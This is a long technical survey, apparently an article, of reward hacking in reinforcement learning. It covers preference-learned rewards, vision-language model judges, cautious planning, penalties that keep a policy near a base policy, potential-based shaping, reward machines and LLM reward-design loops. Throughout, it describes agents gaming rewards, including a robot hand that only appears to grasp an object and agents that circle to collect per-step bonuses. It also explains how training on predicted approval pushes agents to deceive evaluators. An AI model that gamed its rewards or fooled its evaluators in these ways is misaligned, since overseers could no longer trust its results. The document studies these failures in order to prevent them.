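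People judged less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions. With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched those trained on the hand-written reward across eight simulated robot tasks. The comparisons sometimes worked better than the hand-written reward. For a four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright. In the racing game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, which made the game easier to learn. But in Qbert the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds were too short to judge.

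Training an agent directly on predicted approval is risky. If people approve of something that merely looks right, the reward model learns to reward it and the agent learns to produce it. In the standard example, a robot hand hovered between an object and the camera so that it only seemed to grasp the object. The reward model may have predicted the evaluators' approval correctly, because they really did think they were seeing a grasp. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, but someone had to notice the trick first.

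A reward model can also mispredict the evaluators' judgements, even if its average error is low. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise its finding that a reward model with a low prediction error can still lead to high regret once an agent has optimised the learned reward. Regret is the gap between the true return of the trained policy and that of the best possible policy.

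For example, suppose a true success is worth 1, and a reward model is exactly right about 999 of 1,000 clips. The remaining clip shows a useless behaviour worth 0, which the model scores at 10. The model's average error on this data is only 0.01. But an agent that finds the useless behaviour can repeat it in every episode, for ten times the reward of doing the task. Its regret is then 1, the full value of a success, because it achieves nothing. The training error weights each behaviour by how often it occurs in the data, but optimisation can make a rare behaviour common.

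Collecting new comparisons during training helps, because people soon see bad behaviour and mark it down. This protection may not carry over to another agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that training a new policy with a finished reward model can fail. Most earlier work had looked only at agents trained alongside the reward model. In a related test, REvolve's cars were trained from scratch in new environments, with mixed results.

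### When a vision-language model does the judging

Training a robot can take thousands of attempts, which is a lot of video for people to watch. Researchers have therefore tried replacing human evaluators with vision-language models, which process images together with text. An early example, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used a ready-made model called CLIP. Given a one-sentence prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", CLIP supplied the reward used to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in a lotus position.

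General-purpose models are unreliable judges of real robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 vision-language models watch 2,831 videos of robot attempts and rate progress from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with labels that people had verified. No model did well on all types of robots and scenes. GPT-5's ratings were off by an average of 0.28 points on one set of videos and 1.37 on another. The most accurate model was RoboReward 8B, a fairly small model the researchers trained for this task, with an average error of 0.67 points.

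They then used two of the models, and a person, to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The person gave a reward of 1 after each successful attempt and 0 otherwise. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

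The person's judgements produced the best policy on both tasks without an enormous amount of labelling. Training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt took at most 70, so 86 judgements could have been enough, though shorter attempts would have required more.

Better reward models have since narrowed the gap in some settings. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings of robots and people, including many failures. It learns to estimate progress within a video and to predict which of two videos completes the task better. The researchers constructed these comparisons automatically, for example by pairing a success with a failure or playing part of a video backwards, so they needed no new human judgements. On one real-robot task, training with Robometer raised success from 20 to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for the smaller version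 of RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

But policies can exploit Robometer in the same way. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They classified each attempt using the simulator's record of where the drawers were, which the reward models couldn't see. A wrong-drawer failure meant that the robot pulled the upper drawer further out without opening the middle one. They also tried most of the resulting policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per type of reward:

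| Source of the reward | Simulator: success | Simulator: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| True task completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23% | 26% | not tested | not tested |

Unlike the preference studies, this experiment measures a rate of reward hacking. Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, nearly as high as the 0.64 for successes. Training on its scores increased these failures by about 11 percentage points in the simulator, while training on true completion barely changed them. On the real arm, the failure rates under the two rewards differed by 14 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 4 to 25.

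Since success also rose, a developer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training was going well. The usual test of the reward model would have been reassuring too. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was only 54 percent, barely better than a coin toss. Those made up about 17 percent of all failures, and most of the rest were attempts that got nowhere and were easy to score correctly:

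$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85 .$$

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a formula for training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the attempt's reward and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Attempts that score above average become more common, whether or not they succeed. Robometer's average score over all the initial attempts was 0.32, and both successes and wrong-drawer failures scored well above that.

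A rough calculation with the average scores comes close to the measured result. The remaining 69 percent of attempts must have averaged about 0.18. With $1/\beta = 2$, the weights are

$$0.17\,e^{1.28} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.14\,e^{1.22} \approx 0.47, \qquad 0.69\,e^{0.36} \approx 0.99$$

for successes, wrong-drawer failures and the rest. Dividing by their sum gives 30 percent successes and 23 percent wrong-drawer failures, compared with the 27 and 25 percent that Luo and colleagues measured. Robometer never had to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. It only had to score it above the many attempts that got nowhere.

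This also suggests that people can help without watching all of training. They can label attempts by the untrained policy (120 to 512 in these studies) and check whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. Luo and colleagues found that this check was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the check predicted trouble, and the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent.

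They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, and Robometer scores the altered images. Opening the upper drawer earns no reward because the drawer is always back in place in those images. With this change, wrong-drawer failures ended at 16 percent in the simulator and 11 percent on the real arm, about the same as with true completion.

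Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This seems to conflict with the other evidence, but they measured success and did not separately count attempts on the wrong object. Accuracy can predict the success rate well even if it is of little use for predicting a rare kind of failure that scores well.

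The drawer result is evidence against assuming that a model can replace a human judge, especially when the task depends on which of several similar objects the instruction means. It isn't evidence against human judgement, because anyone watching would see the robot open the wrong drawer.

### What people miss in short clips

Human judges also miss things, most predictably rare events. At REvolve's target speed of about 10 metres per second, a 35-second video covers 350 metres. The 200 comparisons in a generation contain 400 clips, or at most 25 for each of the 16 new policies. If one policy crashed every 10 kilometres, far too often for a real car, there would be a 41 percent chance that none of its 25 clips showed a crash, even if each clip came from a different drive.

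The 2,800 clips from a complete search cover only 980 kilometres. The drunk teenager in Knox and colleagues' comparison crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres, so evaluators would probably not see a crash even if every clip showed a driver that bad. They can use the clips to tell a smooth driver from a jerky one, but not to establish that either is safe.

Longer clips would help, but Christiano and colleagues estimate that comparing whole episodes instead of short clips would take about ten times as much human time per comparison. Their evaluators took only three to five seconds per answer on average, so they could spend longer on behaviour that is hard to judge.

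Deception is a greater risk when human judgements are used to train a reward model than when they are used to select reward programs, as in REvolve. With a reward model, the agent trains for predicted approval and may try thousands of behaviours until one looks right to the evaluators. REvolve's agents train on a reward program that contains no information about who is watching, so nothing during training pushes them to fool anyone. Deceptive behaviour can spread only through the selection among 112 programs, which is much weaker pressure. However, people's judgements reach the agent only through GPT-4's code, which can contain mistakes that no video reveals, such as the limit that penalised crashing less than parking.

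Elo ratings are also only relative. If every car in a generation cuts corners, evaluators still have to choose between them, and the car that does it most smoothly gains points. Measuring how common the fault is would require a separate question about each clip, such as whether the car left its lane. REvolve's evaluators already ticked boxes about the driving. With 400 clips per generation, adding a box for a specific fault could have given an estimate of the share of clips showing it, accurate to within about five percentage points.

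## The view that no reward should be fully trusted

Reward formulas contain mistakes, success tests can accept the wrong behaviour, and human judges miss rare crashes, so perhaps no source of reward deserves full trust. On this view, designers should assume that every reward is wrong somewhere, whether a person or a program wrote it, and limit the harm the mistake can do. They can make the agent cautious in situations the reward's writer never considered, keep it close to behaviour they already know, or use only rewards whose form rules out certain exploits. Each method relies less on the reward and more on something else that also has to be right, such as a known policy or a test of success.

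### The written reward as evidence

A designer usually checks a reward in a few situations and keeps it if the agent behaves well in them. The reward may still give arbitrary values to anything those situations didn't include. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

They consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells on a route. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour those weights produce in the design setting. The model assumes that a designer whose intended weights are $w$ writes $\tilde w$ with probability

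$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)} .$$

The product $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ measures how good the resulting behaviour is by the designer's own standards. $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. The number $\beta$ represents the designer's skill: at zero they pick a reward at random, and at high values they almost always pick the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention,

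$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\, P(w),$$

where $P(w)$ is its probability before anyone saw the written reward.

Suppose a robot has to cross a field, and each dirt cell costs 1. In the design setting it can cross six dirt cells or four grass cells. The designer writes a reward that charges 2 for grass, so the robot takes the dirt route. The only alternative was a reward that would have sent it over the grass, and $\beta = 1$. If the designer really thinks grass costs 2, the routes are worth −6 and −8, and the probability of the reward they wrote is

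$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6} + e^{-8}} \approx 0.88 .$$

If they think the penalty for grass is only 1, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is 0.12. If the robot started from even odds, it can now be 88 percent confident that the penalty is 2.

Now suppose the robot meets lava, which was absent from the design setting. The written reward has no term for lava and so effectively charges nothing for it. But a designer who thinks lava costs 20 would have had no reason to write a different reward, because no route in the design setting crossed any. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot's belief stays where it started. Say that was a 20 percent chance that lava costs 20. The robot can take a short route with three dirt cells and one lava cell, or a detour of eight dirt cells:

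| Route | Reward as written | If lava costs 20 | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across the lava | −3 | −23 | −7 | −23 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot crosses the lava if it takes the written reward literally, and also if it recognises that the reward is uncertain but maximises the average over the possible rewards. To avoid the lava, it must also plan cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample many possible reward weights and choose the route whose worst-case reward was highest, which here is the detour.

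They tested this on grid maps. The design maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. Cautious robots entered lava less often than literal ones. The cautious robots also did better in a version that imitates reward hacking, where each robot had two sensors that always agreed on the design maps. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robots went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

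In a harder version, the robot saw each cell only as 50 noisy numbers, and nobody had defined a feature for lava. Caution still helped when the researchers fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. These experiments involved no human designers, so they don't test whether people choose rewards the way the formula assumes.

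The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If an unfamiliar cell might be worth either 20 or −20, the worst case for the short route is still −23, so the robot walks around the cell. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be necessary. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the intended reward, and it is slow in complex worlds because it solves a planning problem for every candidate reward.

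The model of the designer fits an automated search quite well. Eureka keeps a reward because agents trained on it behave well in one simulator, which is roughly what the formula assumes. But Eureka judges behavior by a fitness score, so the inference would recover what the fitness function measures, including its mistakes. The inference would also fail if the loophole already existed in the design setting. OpenAI's boat learned to circle in a lagoon in the same game it was trained on, so a robot using this method would treat the circling as evidence of what the designers wanted.

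### Staying close to known behaviour

Designers can also leave the reward unchanged and restrict how far the agent may move from a base policy, an existing behaviour that they consider acceptable. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines reward hacking as achieving a lower true return than the base policy. It calls a proxy reward $\tilde R$ reasonable if it has a correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits.

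In one traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars shared a road with human drivers. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed, which is correlated with short commutes under ordinary human driving. Cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation under human driving gave no evidence about this case.

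Developers of language models penalise a new policy for choosing different actions from the base policy in the same situation. In long tasks, this penalty can miss large differences in outcome. Suppose the base policy moves a level up or down by one unit at each step, with equal probability. A new policy that moves it up 55 percent of the time differs only slightly from the base policy at any single step. After 1,000 steps, the new policy's level averages 100 units above the start, while the base policy's level is typically within about 32 units of it. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of diabetes treatment. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

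They therefore penalise differences in where the policy spends its time. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and let $\mu_0$ be the same for the base policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1,$$

and the agent maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

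Here $J$ is the discounted average reward per step, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy.

For example, let $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, so that $\lambda = 0.6$, and suppose cars block a ramp in one step out of 1,000 under the base policy. If a new policy blocks ramps for a share $p$ of the time and otherwise drives as before, its penalty is about $19p$. Blocking is then worthwhile only if its reward per step is at least 19 standard deviations higher than that of ordinary driving. The threshold is only about 2 for something that the base policy does a tenth of the time. The penalty therefore discourages new behaviour much more than changes to familiar behaviour.

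Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with chi-squared penalties in both cases:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
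| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same method | not trained |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy reward in all five environments. With the penalty on visited states and actions, it beat the base policy in every one. (The two penalties are identical for a language model that writes a single answer, because there are no later states.) For glucose, the method closed 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. For the pandemic, where the proxy left out the political downside of restrictions, it closed only 11 percent, because the agent avoided the disaster but learned little that was useful.

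These results use whichever penalty weight gave the best true reward, and a designer who doesn't have the true reward can't choose the weight that way. The theory does supply a weight, but it depends on $r$, which is also unknown. This affects the guarantee as well. The improvement in true return, in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

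where $\Delta$ is the improvement in proxy return, also in standard deviations. This holds only if the policy never does anything that the base policy never does. Take a policy with $\Delta = 1.5$ and $\chi^2 = 4$. If $r$ is 0.8, its true return must have risen by at least 0.38. If $r$ is 0.5, the bound is −0.46, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced. Designers would have to estimate $r$, perhaps by having people rate a sample of what the base policy does.

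Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by working out the worst true reward compatible with a given $r$. In the example with $r = 0.8$, it guarantees 0.41 instead of 0.38. They train the agent against that worst case. In the same five kinds of environment, their policies had better worst-case returns than the original method's, and competitive true returns. The better worst-case returns are to be expected, since they optimise for the worst case.

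They also found that the original method undertrained the neural network that estimates how far the agent has strayed from the base policy. As a result, some agents still entered states the base policy had never visited. Updating the network more often greatly reduced this in some environments. Choosing $r$ remains a problem. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen $r$ ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

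### When the good policy is also unfamiliar

A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour can't distinguish a hack from a real improvement if both are far from the base policy. Suppose the base policy earns a proxy return of 10. A much better way of doing the task earns 15 at a distance of 2 from the base policy, and a hack earns 30 at a distance of 3. For the good policy to beat the base policy, the penalty weight must satisfy

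$$15 - 2\lambda > 10, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda < 2.5 .$$

For it to beat the hack, the weight must satisfy

$$15 - 2\lambda > 30 - 3\lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda > 15 .$$

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a single weight does both in four gridworlds, using ten training runs, two measures of distance and two ways of constructing the policies. A suitable weight existed in only about a quarter of the cases, and never in a world where the agent can flip a switch that makes worthless rocks appear to earn 10 points each.

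The test compared only three fixed policies per run, and training might find a fourth that improves on the base policy without hacking the reward. The choice of base policy also matters. Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable weight in at most 30 percent of runs in a tomato-watering world, while Laidlaw and colleagues, who started from a different base policy, got one of their best results in their own tomato-watering world.

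Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experience. When a reward differs noticeably from what a learned reward model predicts, their method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. If these estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the true return for both copies, the true return of a copy trained with an accepted experience is at most $2\varepsilon$ lower than the other's.

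In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents hacked theirs. The method needs some initial experience that is free of hacking. In the tomato world, where a bucket makes every plant look watered, it also needed a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The filter detects only rewards that conflict with what the agent has already learned. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that it would not stop the CoastRunners boat, because the reward for hitting targets would be part of the reward model from the start.

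### Bonuses that cancel out

Some exploits are avoidable through the form of the reward. The classic case is a bonus for progress that an agent can collect again and again. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains this with a bicycle that has to move along a row of four positions to a goal. Each move along the row costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer might add 3 for every forward move. Another option is potential-based shaping. It assigns each position a potential, here 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well, and adds the change in potential to each move. These are the totals without discounting:

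| Behaviour | No bonus | 3 per forward move | Potentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One move forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |

With the simple bonus, every detour adds 1 point, so the bicycle does best if it never arrives. With potentials, a detour costs 2, just as it did originally. The potentials in the middle of any route cancel, which leaves only the two ends:

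$$(3 - 0) + (6 - 3) + (9 - 6) + (9 - 9) = 9 - 0 .$$

Every route to the goal gains the same 9 points, and a loop gains nothing. The discounted form that Zhang and colleagues used, $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from state $s$ to $s'$, cancels in the same way, so policies that are good but not optimal also keep their ranking.

The looping bicycle appeared in a real experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm from 1998, which Klassen quotes. A simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards a goal and lost nothing for driving away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

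*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding a bonus to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the bonus equals the discounted value of some function at the next state minus its value at the current state. Without more knowledge of the environment, a designer can't guarantee that any other kind of bonus will leave the best policy unchanged.

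In tasks with episodes that end, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if the potential is zero in every final state, as Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Suppose this condition is not met, an episode stops after 50 steps, the discount factor is 0.99 and the potential is the fraction of the task completed. An agent that waits at 90 percent completion until the episode ends keeps $0.99^{50} \times 0.9 \approx 0.54$ in reward for unfinished work.

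The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a potential is useful. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potentials leads to the same updates as starting the agent's value estimates at those potentials. Shaping is therefore an initial guess that training can overwrite, though this may take a long time if the guess is bad. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that shifting all the potentials by a constant can change how quickly an agent learns, although it doesn't change which states the potential favours.

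### Potentials from unreliable models

If a potential can be wrong without changing the best policy, it is a natural place to use unreliable judgements. Müller and Kudenko tested this with small vision-language models. They had a model compare two images of a simulated robot and choose the one closer to the goal. They then trained a network on these choices to score each state, and used the scores either directly as a reward or as a potential. In both cases, the agent also received the ordinary reward for success.

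The models were poor at comparing images. Across seven tasks, they chose correctly between 48 and 75 percent of the time, while always picking the first image would have been correct 49.5 percent of the time. One model chose the second image in at least 80 percent of comparisons, regardless of what it showed.

Using the scores directly as reward helped on two of the five tasks where the models did better than chance, opening a window and opening a microwave, but hindered learning a good policy on the other three. Using the same kind of scores as a potential helped on all five. It also helped slightly on the remaining two tasks, where the models' choices were no better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer, agents started slowly but still learned to open the door.

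This is good evidence that the form of a machine-made reward can limit the damage from its errors. Müller and Kudenko attribute the failures under the direct reward to wrong incentives, which would make them reward hacking. However, they measured only the return from the success reward, which is low whether an agent pursues the wrong thing or learns nothing.

Potentials worked less well in a second study. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats generated rewards as hypotheses to test during training. At intervals, it copies the partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward and compares the copies on the same measure of task performance. In a cabinet-opening task, early comparisons were unreliable because the agent was still too weak to reach the states where the rewards differed.

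The candidate rewards in their main experiment were an easy one for early training and stricter ones for later. Agents trained on a strict reward from the start had an average success score of 0.022 at the end of training. A short warm-up on the easy reward, followed by an abrupt switch, raised this to 0.163. When the researchers tried to smooth the switch with a potential made from the agent's old value estimates, the score fell to 0.036. In theory, adding the potential does not change which policy is best, but these agents were still far from the best policy. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a potential can carry outdated estimates into the new phase of training.

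Nor can any potential repair a faulty underlying reward, such as the CoastRunners score.

### Tasks written as automata

A reward machine describes the structure of the underlying task. It is a small automaton that keeps track of which stage the agent has reached and pays a reward when an event moves it to the next one. For a gridworld in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, it could look like this:

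| Current stage | Event | Reward | Next stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | picks up the key | 0.1 | Has had the key |
| Has had the key | opens the door | 0.1 | Door opened |
| Door opened | reaches the goal | 1 | Finished |

Every other event earns no reward and leaves the stage unchanged. If the agent drops the key and picks it up again, it gets no second reward, because the automaton has already left the first stage. With a plain reward of 0.1 for each pickup, 100 pickups would add up to a reward of 10. The agent receives the current stage as an input because otherwise it couldn't tell which event will be rewarded next.

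Designers can also write the task in temporal logic, which has operators for "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$) and "always" ($\mathbf{G}$). The key task, with an added ban on touching lava, becomes

$$\mathbf{F}\bigl(\text{key} \wedge \mathbf{F}(\text{door} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{goal})\bigr) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{lava} .$$

Software can translate many such formulas into automata. Müller and Kudenko mention earlier work that derived potentials from both automata and formulas, so the two approaches combine well.

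Giving each reward only once prevents the loop, but the rewards can still change which policy is best. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, make this point about the one-time bonuses in their own machine-written rewards. For example, if the goal had a second entrance that needed no key, the automaton above would still lead the agent to fetch a key.

The specification also has to be complete, and the program has to detect the events correctly. In the two-handed kettle task, "eventually the spout is at the bucket" is satisfied even if the kettle never tips. Adding "eventually there is water in the bucket" would fix this if the simulator can detect water. Someone still has to notice such an omission, though it is easier to spot in a temporal-logic formula than in a page of reward code.

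Language models can list the stages of a task, but not very reliably. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, had a 14-billion-parameter model list the subgoals for 20 gridworld tasks. Such a list is a simple automaton in which each stage leads to the next. The model's lists covered only 54.8 percent of the subgoals in human-written lists. They averaged eight subgoals, about five of which matched nothing in the human lists. The scoring relied on shared words, so it may have missed some correct paraphrases. Even so, an agent whose reward depended on these lists would probably skip necessary steps and waste time on invented ones. In a trial run on a key-and-door task, the program that checked for completed subgoals used a different vocabulary from the model's plans.

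Hounwanou and colleagues use the lists only for guidance. A language model scores how close state $s$ is to fulfilling the current subgoal $g$, and these scores serve as potentials:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g).$$

They argue that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy. They checked this in a three-state world, where potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the ordinary reward did not change the best policy.

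But the check doesn't involve a change of subgoal, and the terms in the formula don't cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose the first subgoal is to pick up the key. When the agent does so, the score rises from 0 to 1, which earns 0.99 with a discount factor of 0.99. The subgoal then changes to opening the door, for which the score is 0. If the agent now drops the key, it loses nothing, because the score for the door stays at 0. The system periodically asks the language model for a new plan, and a sensible plan would start with picking up the key, which earns another 0.99. The agent can repeat this until the episode ends, much like the bicycle riding in circles.

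The remedy is to use the new subgoal $g'$ in the first term,

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s', g') - \Phi(s, g),$$

which makes the potential a function of the state and the subgoal together. Picking up the key then earns nothing at the moment the subgoal changes, and the scores cancel along any route. If the new plan makes the key the current subgoal again, that change cancels too.

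## Whether a design loop can detect reward hacking

If an agent keeps dropping a key and picking it up again for more reward, the problem is easy to fix once someone notices it. An automated design loop has to detect such cases from its own measurements. Wang and colleagues, who treat reward design by language models as debugging, ran the most detailed test of whether a loop can do this. Their loop measures each agent's performance and tries to diagnose what is wrong with its reward.

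### A reward for walking

Wang and colleagues mainly used MiniGrid, a collection of gridworlds. In one of them, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The agent gets no reward until it reaches the goal, and then at most 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote Python functions that add rewards along the way.

One of these functions added 0.02 for every step forward. This looks like harmless encouragement to explore, but 50 steps are worth as much as finishing the task. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, an agent that never stops walking can collect up to

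$$0.02\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99} = 2 .$$

So an agent standing next to the goal can finish for at most 1 or keep walking for up to 2. In a small room it also has to turn, which pays nothing. But even if it turns after every single step, walking is worth

$$\frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 1.005,$$

which is still slightly more than finishing.

The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5 percent of episodes. This is reward hacking rather than a failure to learn, because the reward function gives more reward for circling than for reaching the goal.

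### The detection rule

In each round of the loop, an agent trains on the current reward for 500 episodes. If it succeeds less than 95 percent of the time, Haiku receives the code, the agent's success rate and average reward per episode, and any warnings, and then revises the reward. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains from scratch on the final version for 3,000 episodes. There are three possible warnings:

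| Warning | Average reward per episode | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | above 0.5 | below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | below 0.1 | below 10% |
| Plateau | any | 10–70%, and improving by less than 5 points after more than 1,000 episodes |

The first rule catches the circling agent, which would earn about 2 in an episode with 100 steps forward. Wang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking. It can also flag an agent that is making the progress the designers wanted. In one run, Haiku raised the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 each. An agent that always got through the door but had only begun to find the goal would then earn more than 1 per episode and trigger the warning.

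The rule also depends on the absolute level of the reward, which the language model controls. Suppose the reward function subtracted 2 at the start of every episode. Circling would still earn more reward than finishing, but the circling agent's average reward would fall to about 0. The loop would then warn that the shaping was too weak, and Haiku might respond by raising the bonus for walking. Comparing the total reward of failed and successful episodes would avoid this problem, because the subtraction lowers both equally.

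Finally, the rule can't detect an agent that exploits the reward and still succeeds. An agent could walk in circles until just before the time limit and then step onto the goal, collecting both rewards with a success rate of 100 percent.

### Success rates before and after refinement

These are average success rates over ten runs, each with its own generated reward:

| Task | No added reward | Haiku's first reward | After refinement | Hand-written reward |
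| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

One DoorKey run shows how refinement can work. Haiku's first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore added as much reward as opening the door, and the agent succeeded 29 percent of the time. Haiku removed the per-step reward for holding the key, and success in the test runs rose to 67 and then 78 percent. The final reward used one-time bonuses and a penalty for standing still too long, and success reached 99 percent.

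DoorKey suits this approach because success there depends almost entirely on the reward function. When Wang and colleagues trained five agents on each of five generated rewards, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variation in success. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it accounted for only 7 percent, so repairing the reward can help much less. Both estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, especially the one for Hopper.

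Success rates don't show how much reward hacking the loop removed. After refinement, at most 2.4 percent of DoorKey episodes can involve a hack that keeps the agent from the goal. Under Haiku's first rewards, 41.7 percent of episodes failed, but these failures had several causes. When Wang and colleagues reviewed the code, they repeatedly found per-step rewards that outweighed the reward for completing the task. They also found misunderstandings, such as treating the number for "turn left" as a direction of movement. They didn't count how many failures came from each cause.

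### How much the diagnosis contributed

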